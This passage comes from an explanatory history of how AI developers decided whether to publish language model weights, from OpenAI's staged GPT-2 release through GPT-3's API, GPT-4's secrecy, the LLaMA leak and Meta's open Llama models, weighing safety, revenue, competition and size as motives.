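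All these projects ran on Google's computers. Gokaslan thought Google's cloud division wanted research papers that showed off its chips, and he said the division had asked the students to publish quietly. A company that sells computing power gains when more people train large models, whether or not the developers have agreed to be careful.

Several companies did follow OpenAI:

- Hugging Face, which normally shares its work, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did.
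- AI21, an Israeli company, thought the fear of fake news exaggerated but waited out of "respect for our colleagues".
- NVIDIA published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but kept the weights. Cameron said this was to avoid bad press.
- Microsoft withheld the weights of a model with 17 billion parameters in early 2020, also because of the risks, according to Cameron.

So one developer's restraint could influence others without any agreement or law. AI21 deferred to a judgement it did not share, and if Cameron is right about NVIDIA, fear of disapproval influenced the company, as one would expect of a norm. But much of this evidence comes from an OpenAI employee with an interest in the experiment's success, and Shevlane could not interview the people behind several of these decisions. Hugging Face also assumed that OpenAI would publish soon, and waiting a few months is much easier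 than never publishing.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download something similar to the largest GPT-2. Companies proved easier to influence than universities, because they review papers before publication and employ lawyers and press officers who worry about scandals. No one person can tell academics in many countries to wait.

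OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 on 5 November, eleven weeks after the Brown students published their copy. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the decision to the minimal evidence of misuse, the research on detection, and useful applications such as completing code and correcting grammar. They also acknowledged that determined people could copy the model whatever OpenAI did. Cameron told Shevlane that the existing copies had contributed to the decision. A later account, OpenAI (2024), mentions only the lack of significant misuse.

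### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. It had shown GPT-2 to journalists before other scientists could try it, and it was raising money in 2019. Shevlane notes that this suspicion is hard to avoid, because a developer that calls its model dangerous is also calling it impressive. OpenAI staff answered that AI researchers could not deal with misuse alone, so the public and governments had to hear about it. According to Cameron, the staff did want attention, but for a change in publishing habits.

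Academics also complained that OpenAI had shut them out. Zellers said his university was offered only a demonstration of a smaller version, which was too restricted for the research his team planned, so they built their own model, Grover. He argued that researchers needed the strongest models to prepare defences, and that Grover was good at recognising the fake news it wrote. Solaiman and colleagues replied that publishing a model also helps attackers and that no detector is impenetrable. Another OpenAI employee told Shevlane that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how somebody might use a model to topple a government, which was a question for disinformation experts.

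The complaint about access was more damaging. The Grover team and the Brown students built their own models partly because they could not study OpenAI's, so the restrictions helped produce the copies that undermined them. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that negotiating a separate agreement with each partner did not scale.

Others doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous. By the standard measures it was a small advance on earlier models, and one researcher joked that a slightly better score at predicting Wikipedia text had made it "dangerous now". Critics also thought its writing was too unreliable to be useful to criminals. OpenAI partly conceded this in November, when it reported that it was still difficult to produce convincing text consistently without a person checking it. It had also started with little evidence. In April 2019 a colleague told Cameron that OpenAI was "nowhere near" having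 enough research to make good decisions about release.

Some of Shevlane's interviewees completely rejected the idea that researchers should control what they publish. The most senior researcher at a large company's laboratory could not imagine a model that would do more harm than good, because he considered knowledge beneficial on the whole. A doctoral student in Canada expected everything he worked on to be "pretty harmful" but thought someone else would do it if he stopped. The interviews, which also covered GPT-3 and conference ethics rules, can't show how common each opinion was, but many of the objections would have applied to any model, however strong the evidence of danger.

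### Whether the caution was needless

The lack of observed misuse does not settle this. OpenAI watched public forums, where the most capable attackers were least likely to talk. Those attackers could not download the largest version for most of the nine months, so the record is weak evidence of what they would have done with it in February. The report's evidence also ends in November 2019, just as OpenAI gave everyone access to its own copy.

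There is no good evidence that the delay prevented harm. When OpenAI released the full model, the 774-million-parameter version, which was nearly as convincing, had been public since August, and the Brown copy had been available for eleven weeks. Neither had led to a visible increase in machine-written propaganda. OpenAI concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had thought. The delay also held up outside research and led others to use computing time to rebuild a model that already existed.

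OpenAI knew none of this in February 2019. Publication is irreversible, so waiting a few months was reasonable, even though the danger OpenAI feared did not appear in that time.

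## GPT-3 and the move to paid access without weights, 2020 to 2022

By November 2019 OpenAI had published every version of GPT-2. It described the successor, GPT-3, in a paper in May 2020 and began offering it through an API on 11 June, but did not publish the weights.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and needed over 100 times as much computing to train. Its main novelty was that users could give it a new task by showing it an example or two. For instance, it could translate "cheese" into French after being shown that "sea otter" is "loutre de mer". It could also write fake news that readers generally could not tell from real articles, the ability that had worried OpenAI in 2019.

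OpenAI's researchers tried not to attract attention to GPT-3. Cameron, the employee who had called the GPT-2 decision symbolic, told Shevlane that they delayed the paper and then released "just a really big, dull paper" because of their concerns about AGI. The API began separately, in about January 2020, when some researchers proposed an interface that would let colleagues experiment with the model. Staff soon realised that it might sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron said that showing OpenAI could make money helped that relationship. But a product needs publicity, and in July early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software. Within days the number of tweets about GPT-3 rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours.

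### Access by application

The API started as a private trial, free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Developers had to apply, and OpenAI reviewed each product before it could go live. In its launch post, updated that September, OpenAI (2020) said it asked how risky and open-ended the product was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It also said it would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns.

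OpenAI worried most about open-ended products, because a tool that writes unlimited text on any subject would suit a propagandist. A chatbot that only answers mathematics questions is much safer. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that a developer could build one with software that places each user's question in a template of sample questions and answers, including one where the chatbot declines to discuss an American election. OpenAI could read what the software sent, so in theory it could notice if the developer later dropped the restriction.

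Academics could apply for access too, but OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants and admitted very few at first. The API solved one problem from the GPT-2 episode, because researchers could now study a model without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy.

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reported that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles, but it found in a trial that the limit made little difference to rule-breaking. By this time, OpenAI was confident enough in its monitoring to end the waiting list.

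This evidence is one-sided, though, because OpenAI was reporting on its own product. It was still considering whether to share statistics on incidents, and it could not count misuse it had not detected.

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, and that customers could keep using the API as before. Microsoft (2020) said it would "exclusively license" the model, though OpenAI did not use the word "exclusively" in its announcement. An exclusive licence is worth little if anyone can download the model, so Microsoft now had a reason to want the weights withheld.

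### OpenAI's three reasons

In the launch post OpenAI explained why it was selling access instead of publishing the models:

- **Revenue:** Selling access "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts".
- **Size:** The models were "very expensive to run", so few organisations except larger companies could have used the weights.
- **Misuse:** An API felt "inherently safer", because OpenAI could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to be harmful.

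VentureBeat's launch report, *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, quoted the statement about misuse, so the statement probably predates OpenAI's September update.

Each reason has different implications for which later models OpenAI would withhold. If revenue was the deciding reason, OpenAI would withhold any model it could sell, even a harmless one, for as long as it made money.

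A model's size is a weak reason for withholding its weights, because OpenAI could have published the weights and sold access as well. If size was decisive, OpenAI would publish small models, and would publish large ones once they became cheaper to run. Running a model the size of GPT-3 was not prohibitively expensive either. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, estimates that a person could run BLOOM, an open-weight model of about that size, for 24 hours for $240 and generate 150 million words. The same amount of text from OpenAI's API would have cost $4,000. Expertise was a bigger obstacle than the price of computing, because setting up BLOOM would take a very good computer science graduate about three months.

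If the risk of misuse determined how OpenAI released its models, it would widen access as it learned that a model was safe enough. Ending the waiting list for GPT-3 fits this. OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full after seeing little misuse, but it had already caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3. Keeping GPT-3's weights private is therefore consistent with caution as well as with profit.

OpenAI continued to publish the weights of other models, including CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, in 2021 and Whisper, which turns speech into text, in 2022. In a 2024 submission to the American government, OpenAI counted both among its state-of-the-art models. They were much smaller than GPT-3, were not OpenAI's main product and could not write propaganda, so none of the three reasons for withholding GPT-3 applied to them. Their release shows that OpenAI had no general rule against publishing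 weights, but it does not show which reason mattered most for GPT-3. In the 2024 submission, OpenAI repeated the points about revenue and misuse but left out size. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, offers better evidence of the company's motives.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A few months before GPT-3, Shevlane and Dafoe examined the argument about misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked whether a rule from computer security applies to AI. Under that rule, which critics of the GPT-2 decision often borrowed, researchers who find a flaw in a program warn its maker and then publish.

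Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and could not have got it otherwise. It helps defenders if it tells them something new and a good defence exists that they can put in place widely without great expense. Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers may well have found the flaw without the publication.

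Publication helps attackers more in some other fields than it does in software. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge is a more extreme case, because the design doesn't help anyone build defenses such as bunkers.

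Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI often resembled these harder cases, because it can exploit ordinary human habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. A detector for artificial speech might help, but the phone company would have to monitor calls to use it.

Publishing a result most helps people with the skill to use it but not to produce it. For model weights, these are people who can run a model but can't afford to train it. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train, so this group was large.

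Researchers often argue that publishing is harmless because somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this argument and told researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A person who accepts a norm would reason this way, but a developer that does so alone may lose customers and credit to a competitor that publishes anyway.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, but they did not measure how often. They also did not consider accidents or the benefits of publication to science and the economy, so research that makes misuse somewhat easier could still be worth publishing.

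### Structured access

Shevlane's *Structured Access* offers a way to keep some of those benefits. A developer usually has to either publish information or keep it secret, but a model is also a tool, which people can use without knowing how to build it. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

The arrangement requires two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use a model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model diagnosing patients could remove medical text from the training data or refuse customers who want it for that. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers provides most of this protection, and limiting the number of questions users can ask makes it harder to train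 a copy on the model's answers.

By this definition the staged release of GPT-2 was not structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. Microsoft's researchers had a similar problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT, which sometimes produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users needed a substitute for that code to get any replies, and those who found one online could use the model without restriction.

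Some researchers have tried to protect models that run on the user's machine, for example by encrypting the weights or by making a model fail if anyone changes them. Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle" and prefers to keep models on a server. A researcher could then send the developer a program that analyses the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results.

One objection to structured access is that it gives developers too much power. Shevlane replies that publishing weights distributes the freedom to use a model, but gives nobody a say in how others use it. The people who gain most from a technology may also be powerful already. An employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss, for example. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could decide who gets access to what. This is a good answer in principle, but OpenAI made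 those decisions itself for GPT-3, so customers who disagreed with its rules had no independent body to appeal to.

Structured access also depends on what other developers do. In his dissertation, Shevlane points out that several companies can sell similar models without undermining structured access, provided they all guard against misuse, but that one freely downloadable equivalent would largely defeat its purpose. When he wrote in February 2022, roughly two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an equivalent. A GPT-2 equivalent had taken four to seven months to appear. He attributed the difference to the cost of computing and the engineering skill required, not to restraint by people who could have published a copy.

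### Other developers that withheld their models

Most companies that built comparable language models in these years kept the weights, but they gave different reasons or none at all.

Google was inconsistent about publishing weights. It published those of T5, with 11 billion parameters, in October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the largest GPT-2. It also published Switch Transformer in 2021, but in 2022 it withheld LaMDA, a conversational model, and PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that "ethical concerns were the single most important reason" and that her managers were genuinely worried about misuse. She added that Google was sceptical of such models even in its own products, so it was forgoing some uses of them.

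DeepMind had finished Gopher, a model better than GPT-3, by December 2020, but did not publish a paper on it until a year later. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have published about nine months sooner, and attributes the delay partly to a wish to postpone wide access to a powerful model. The delay is stronger evidence of caution than withholding the weights alone, because it also postponed DeepMind's scientific credit for the work.

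AI21 and Cohere sold access to their models. AI21 had withheld a model in 2019 out of respect for OpenAI's judgement. It said it offered its new model, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, through an API to speed up AI development and give more people access. That explains why AI21 offered an API but not why it withheld the weights. Its business of selling access is enough to explain that, as is Cohere's. In China, the computer maker Inspur also offered its model, Yuan 1.0, through an API.

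Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, was not yet selling a model and had not published the weights of those it had trained. In its statement on the joint recommendations of June 2022, Anthropic said that large language models had "significant inherent safety issues" but did not mention weights.

Withholding weights was common by 2022, but it is hard to call it a norm, because the companies that sold access would have lost income by publishing them. Google and DeepMind are better candidates for having followed a norm, since neither was selling its model, although each had competitors who could have learned from the weights.

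### The joint recommendations of June 2022

On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 published advice for anyone who develops or offers large language models. They did not ask anyone to withhold weights. According to OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), the three companies based the advice on their experience with APIs but hoped it would be useful "regardless of release strategy", including for developers who open-source their models.

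They asked developers to:

- forbid harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and build systems to enforce the rules
- test models for bias and other faults, and document known weaknesses
- consult people from varied backgrounds, publish what they learn about misuse, and treat the workers who review a model's output with respect

Some of this would be difficult for a developer that publishes weights, because the suggested enforcement measures included rate limits, monitoring, and approval of each product, all of which require control of the servers. But the companies said only that enforcement "may include" these measures. OpenAI had been more explicit in March, when it wrote in its account of misuse that it was not suggesting everyone adopt the same approach, and that it could be valuable for different developers to release models in different ways.

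Anthropic, Google and Microsoft gave statements supporting the recommendations. Meta, which had released a large model a month earlier, was not among the supporters. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's research centre on such models, welcomed the recommendations but wanted more voices from universities, industry and civil society. Developers faced no penalty for ignoring the recommendations, and the companies that wrote them expected them to change. They were an early attempt to agree on safeguards, but they left each developer to decide whether to release its weights.

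### The developers who published

Several groups decided the other way, and most of them were reacting to the closed models.

| Date | Model | Publisher | Who could download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and June 2021 | GPT-Neo (up to 2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) | EleutherAI | Anyone |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B (20 billion) | EleutherAI | Anyone |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B (175 billion) | Meta | Researchers whom Meta approved, for non-commercial use |
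| July 2022 | BLOOM (176 billion) | BigScience | Anyone, under a licence forbidding listed harmful uses |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion (an image generator) | Stability AI | Anyone, under a similar licence |

EleutherAI was a volunteer collective that wanted to reproduce GPT-3 and give independent researchers a model to study, including for work on AI safety. Connor Leahy, the student who had agreed not to publish his copy of GPT-2, was one of its founders. He still worried about powerful AI, and told Shevlane that GPT-3 was "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done", because it had persuaded other researchers that simply making models larger would work. He was objecting to what OpenAI had revealed about its methods. In 2022 he started a company, Conjecture, which decided not to publish its models by default, while EleutherAI continued to publish.

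Meta's researchers complained that restricted access had held back the study of how large models work and of problems such as bias. Meta published its training code openly but vetted requests for its largest model, OPT-175B, which made that model less open than GPT-NeoX-20B. The Grover team had taken a similar approach in 2019.

BLOOM came from a year-long project of more than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries, according to BigScience (2022). They wanted more than a few companies to be able to create or fully examine such models. Stability AI aimed at the general public and said it wanted billions of people to be able to make art. Its licence came too late to restrain people who already had a leaked copy of its model.

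OpenAI's restrictions had prompted others to copy GPT-2, and now they prompted open alternatives to GPT-3. This time the publishers included Meta, which could afford to train very large models and did not depend on selling access to them.

### How fast models like GPT-3 spread

Cottier studied nine language models to find out how other groups gained the ability to build or use something like GPT-3. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it had the same general design and was trained with at least comparable computing power. He also interviewed or emailed about 30 experts.

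DeepMind had a better model within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. The first model of about equal quality that outsiders could download, OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper and was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Even in November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model clearly better than GPT-3. The closest candidate was GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu, but users needed approval to get the weights.

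Money was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Cottier's estimates for computing are rough:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (range 5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All computing, including experiments and failures | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run therefore became about seven times cheaper in two years, mostly because of better chips. Published research and shared software also made the job easier. A delay that depends on cost shortens as the cost falls, even if the original developer releases nothing.

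Cottier found that developers were much more willing to publish their methods than their weights. In all nine cases they disclosed the model's design and training settings. He estimated that knowing the settings saves about 8% of the computing needed to copy a model like GPT-3, and shortened EleutherAI's work on GPT-NeoX-20B by about a month. The lack of published training code probably delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by only two weeks.

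Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. In Cottier's view, they lacked only the knowledge that such a large model would be so useful, and OpenAI gave them that in its paper. He guessed that without the papers on GPT-3 and on how performance improves with size, another developer would have taken about six months (his range was one to eighteen) to make the same discovery.

These figures come from a few similar models, and Cottier warned that many of his conclusions depended on intuition. He also wanted to slow the spread of such models because he thought this would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but readers can accept his distinction between kinds of delay without sharing that aim. OpenAI's closest competitors learned what they needed from its paper and caught up within months. The university researchers and small companies who wanted the weights waited nearly two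 years, as did anyone who wanted to misuse them outside OpenAI's control.

Cottier was 70% confident that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would publish less in future. He expected them to do so to protect commercial secrets and stay ahead, and because they feared regulation and misuse.

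## GPT-4, Llama and the split among developers, 2023 to 2024

Cottier had expected the leading developers to publish less, and OpenAI soon did. On 14 March 2023 it announced GPT-4 but withheld the weights and most of the kinds of technical detail it had published about GPT-3. Eleven days earlier, someone had leaked the weights of a new language model from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta deliberately published the weights of its next models.

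### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

GPT-4 was a large improvement on its predecessors. It scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that the model was a transformer, the usual design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned using people's feedback. The report left out the model's size, other details of its architecture and training method, the hardware, the amount of computing, and how OpenAI had assembled the data.

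OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not rank these reasons or explain how knowing the number of parameters would help anyone do harm.

Even the research results in the report left out what a competitor would most want to know. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller models, some trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing, using the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*:

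- *L* is the model's error in predicting text, and *C* is the computing used to train it.
- *a* and *b* describe how the error falls as computing grows.
- *c* is the error that would remain however much computing OpenAI used.

OpenAI printed the formula without the values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and its chart showed computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could see that the prediction had worked but could not calculate how much computing GPT-4 had needed. A year later, *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) gave the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 but could only repeat OpenAI's general description of GPT-4.

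OpenAI did publish its software for testing models and a long account of GPT-4's risks. It also promised further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### "We were wrong"

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, published in The Verge the day after the announcement. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build, and that many companies wanted to build the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became able to cause a great deal of harm.

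When asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing AI was a bad idea if it was going to be extremely powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

This answer is hard to reconcile with his email of January 2016, in which he defended sharing as a temporary strategy and expected OpenAI to become less open later. If that was the plan, OpenAI had carried it out by 2023 and had no mistake to admit. He may have meant that OpenAI was wrong to present openness as a principle.

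Sutskever's critics thought secrecy would make GPT-4 less safe. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that nobody could judge where the model would fail without knowing its training data, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have driven in snow. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, accepted the business reasons for secrecy but asked how researchers were supposed to suggest fixes. Sutskever agreed that more people studying the models would be good, and OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. Others mocked the company's name and suggested "ClosedAI" instead (Fortune, 2023).

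Some observers also suspected a legal motive, since artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators over copyrighted training data. Sutskever said OpenAI withheld its data for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters, because "training data is technology". He did not reply when asked whether the data contained pirated material. Fear of lawsuits could explain OpenAI's secrecy about its data but not about the model's size.

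Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details. But she worried about concentrated power, and said individual companies should not make these decisions. She wanted agreed practices and independent scrutiny of whether to release particular models.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta had announced its model, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. As with OPT-175B the year before, Meta gave the weights to researchers it approved. CyberScoop reported that Meta granted access case by case. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

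Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that each extra research partner makes a leak more likely. Meta vetted the first recipients, but it could not control who got later copies.

LLaMA was also much easier to run than earlier models of similar ability. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, Meta claimed that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which was 13 times as large, on many tests. That version ran on a single specialised chip that cost a few dollars an hour to rent. Users still needed technical skill, and some struggled to get good text from the model, partly because Meta had not fine-tuned it for conversation. Still, if Meta's claim was right, anyone could now download a model that did better than GPT-3 on many tests, nearly three years after OpenAI described GPT-3.

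People disagreed at once about the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use and that there seemed to be no documented cases. This is weak evidence that misuse was rare, because their narrow definition of malicious use excluded websites full of machine-written spam, and OpenAI had reported a year earlier that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3. They also made the observation too soon for it to cover LLaMA.

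The leak mostly constrained people who followed the rules. Researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. *Runaway LLaMA* points out that they withheld Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta, though anyone willing to ignore the licence could use the leaked LLaMA weights. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, favoured open research but told The Verge that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics and make it harder for people to release models.

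### Llama 2, Llama 3 and Zuckerberg's essay

Meta published Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, in July 2023. This time anyone who accepted the licence could download it, and companies with up to 700 million monthly users could use it commercially for free. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. On 23 July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and, in Meta's own tests, performed about as well as the best closed models.

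Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy that day in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared AI to operating systems, where companies had sold closed versions of Unix until Linux, which anyone could modify, became the standard. He expected open models to become the standard too, because customers want to adapt a model, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier.

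Mark Zuckerberg gave commercial reasons for publishing Llama's weights. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want a competitor to control AI in the same way. If many developers built on Llama, Meta would also benefit from their tools and improvements. He thought AI was so competitive that Meta would not lose a large advantage by giving away any one model.

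Zuckerberg also argued that open models would be safer. He thought accidents were less likely because more people could inspect the models. For deliberate misuse, he wanted to count only harm that people could not already do with a search engine, which is the marginal-risk standard. If individuals did gain dangerous new abilities, he expected large institutions with more computing power to restrain them. He also argued that hostile states would steal closed models anyway, so withholding the weights would mainly disadvantage America and its allies.

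Zuckerberg's answer about individuals, much like Altman's in 2015, is most convincing for spam or hacking, where a defender can run the same model on more machines. More computing power helps much less against someone who has already released a pathogen. The point about theft is plausible, since 405 billion parameters at two bytes each take 810 GB, which fits on a portable drive. But publication gives the weights to everyone, not just to the one state that would have stolen them. A company worried about spies could also improve its security.

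Zuckerberg believed openness served both safety and profit, so his essay is poor evidence of what Meta would do if the two conflicted. His commercial reasons depended on Meta's position at the time, and Meta later reversed its policy for its best models.

### Mistral and xAI

Mistral, founded in Paris by former researchers from Meta and DeepMind, published the weights of its first model in September 2023 under a licence with almost no restrictions. In February 2024 it began selling access to a more capable model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. The company's need for income is enough to explain why it withheld them.

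Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters, on 17 March 2024, less than three weeks after he sued OpenAI for abandoning openness. Later that month xAI announced an improved version, Grok-1.5, without publishing its weights. At the 2026 trial, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, a lawyer for OpenAI asked the jury why Musk had set up xAI for profit if he really believed that advanced AI required a non-profit, open-source company.

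### OpenAI's advice to the American government

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, asked for comments on models with widely available weights. OpenAI replied on 27 March that open weights and API access were both useful, and that the best American AI industry would include both. It did not ask the government to forbid the publication of weights or other developers to stop publishing them.

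OpenAI's main evidence for keeping control of its weights was that it and Microsoft had recently found state-linked groups using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. OpenAI wrote that with the weights, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without contacting the company. This is correct, and being able to detect and cut off such users is a real advantage of API access. But OpenAI did not show how much the models had helped the attackers, or whether the attackers moved to a downloadable model after losing access.

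OpenAI also described its Preparedness Framework, under which it tested its models for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and rated each risk Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI would not release a model rated High unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium, and would not train one rated Critical.

OpenAI recommended that before publishing a model's weights, developers also test versions modified as an attacker might modify them, including by fine-tuning. If a model helps with a biological attack only after further training on laboratory manuals, a test of the original version would miss the danger. OpenAI already ran some tests of this kind on its own models.

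These rules imply that OpenAI might be able to sell access to a model but not publish it if filters and monitoring were keeping its risk at Medium, because publication would remove those protections. OpenAI did not draw this conclusion outright. It suggested that if a future model posed severe risks, society might have to prepare for its release, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to the model for defence. It compared this to warning a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. Shevlane and Dafoe had doubted that this comparison would often work for AI.

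Only models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more would need such tests. OpenAI thought that smaller models were unlikely to cause catastrophes and that testing could use up much of a small developer's budget.

The submission also weakens the safety argument for withholding GPT-4's weights. OpenAI conceded that the loss of safeguards had "limited consequences" at the time, because even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky". Its own study had found that GPT-4 posed no significant marginal risk of helping someone create a biological threat.

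### Why OpenAI stopped publishing its weights

People commonly give four explanations for why OpenAI stopped releasing weights: its leaders believed that publication was dangerous, they needed revenue to satisfy investors, they wanted to stay ahead of competitors, or the models became too large for most people to run. These can all be partly true. The table shows which explanations each event supports.

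| Date | Event | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Sutskever expects OpenAI to become less open as it gets closer to building AI | Safety |
| March 2018 | A Microsoft executive describes OpenAI's planned commercial arm as "closed" | Revenue |
| November 2019 | OpenAI publishes the largest GPT-2, four months after Microsoft invests $1 billion | Safety or size |
| June 2020 | OpenAI sells access to GPT-3 without publishing the weights | All four |
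| October 2022 | Altman proposes publishing a model about as capable as GPT-3 | Competition |
| March 2023 | OpenAI withholds GPT-4's weights | All four |
| March 2023 | OpenAI also withholds GPT-4's size and training method | Competition, perhaps safety |
| April 2023 | Sutskever says safety is not yet the main reason | Competition |
| March 2024 | OpenAI does not rate its best models as especially risky | Any except safety |

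Size is the weakest explanation for why OpenAI stopped publishing weights. The models it did publish, such as GPT-2, CLIP and Whisper, were all small, but it also withheld the smaller versions of GPT-3, called ada, babbage and curie, while selling access to them. LLaMA then showed that a model with ability comparable to GPT-3's could run on one chip. Size also can't explain why OpenAI kept GPT-4's parameter count secret, since publishing that number takes no effort.

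**Safety** is the motive with the oldest evidence. Sutskever wrote his 2016 email three years before OpenAI had a for-profit arm or an investment from Microsoft, so he did not invent the concern to protect a product. OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-2 after watching for misuse also fits this motive. But in 2023 Sutskever twice declined to give safety as the main reason for closing. Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) records the second occasion, on 26 April, when an interviewer asked whether safety or the need for money from Microsoft and others had driven the decision. Sutskever said that capabilities were "still not that high" and that the field was "in the competitive phase". He expected safety to become the obvious reason once a model could, for example, set up and run a biological laboratory by itself.

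This is strong evidence because citing safety would have made OpenAI look better. But it is only one man's account, and OpenAI's report had listed both reasons without ranking them. Such statements also don't rule out a different safety motive. OpenAI might have hidden its methods to avoid helping others build powerful models faster, which was Bostrom's concern about racing. Outsiders can't distinguish that motive from a wish to protect a lead.

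Revenue became more important as OpenAI's costs grew. Fortune (2019) explained that OpenAI had to pay for computing that its corporate competitors got from their own cloud businesses. Musk had already written, in emails quoted by Fortune (2024), "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested that July.

Internal documents reported by GeekWire show that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had heard about OpenAI's commercial plans by March 2018. He wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew that it might use their "open effort" to build "a closed, for profit thing". Weeks later, OpenAI published its Charter, which gave only safety and security as reasons to publish less. The 2019 deal gave Microsoft a commercial licence and an effective veto over major OpenAI decisions, such as a merger or restructuring.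 In 2022 the goal cited most often inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue, and Altman told staff that Microsoft needed to see that revenue before investing up to $10 billion more.

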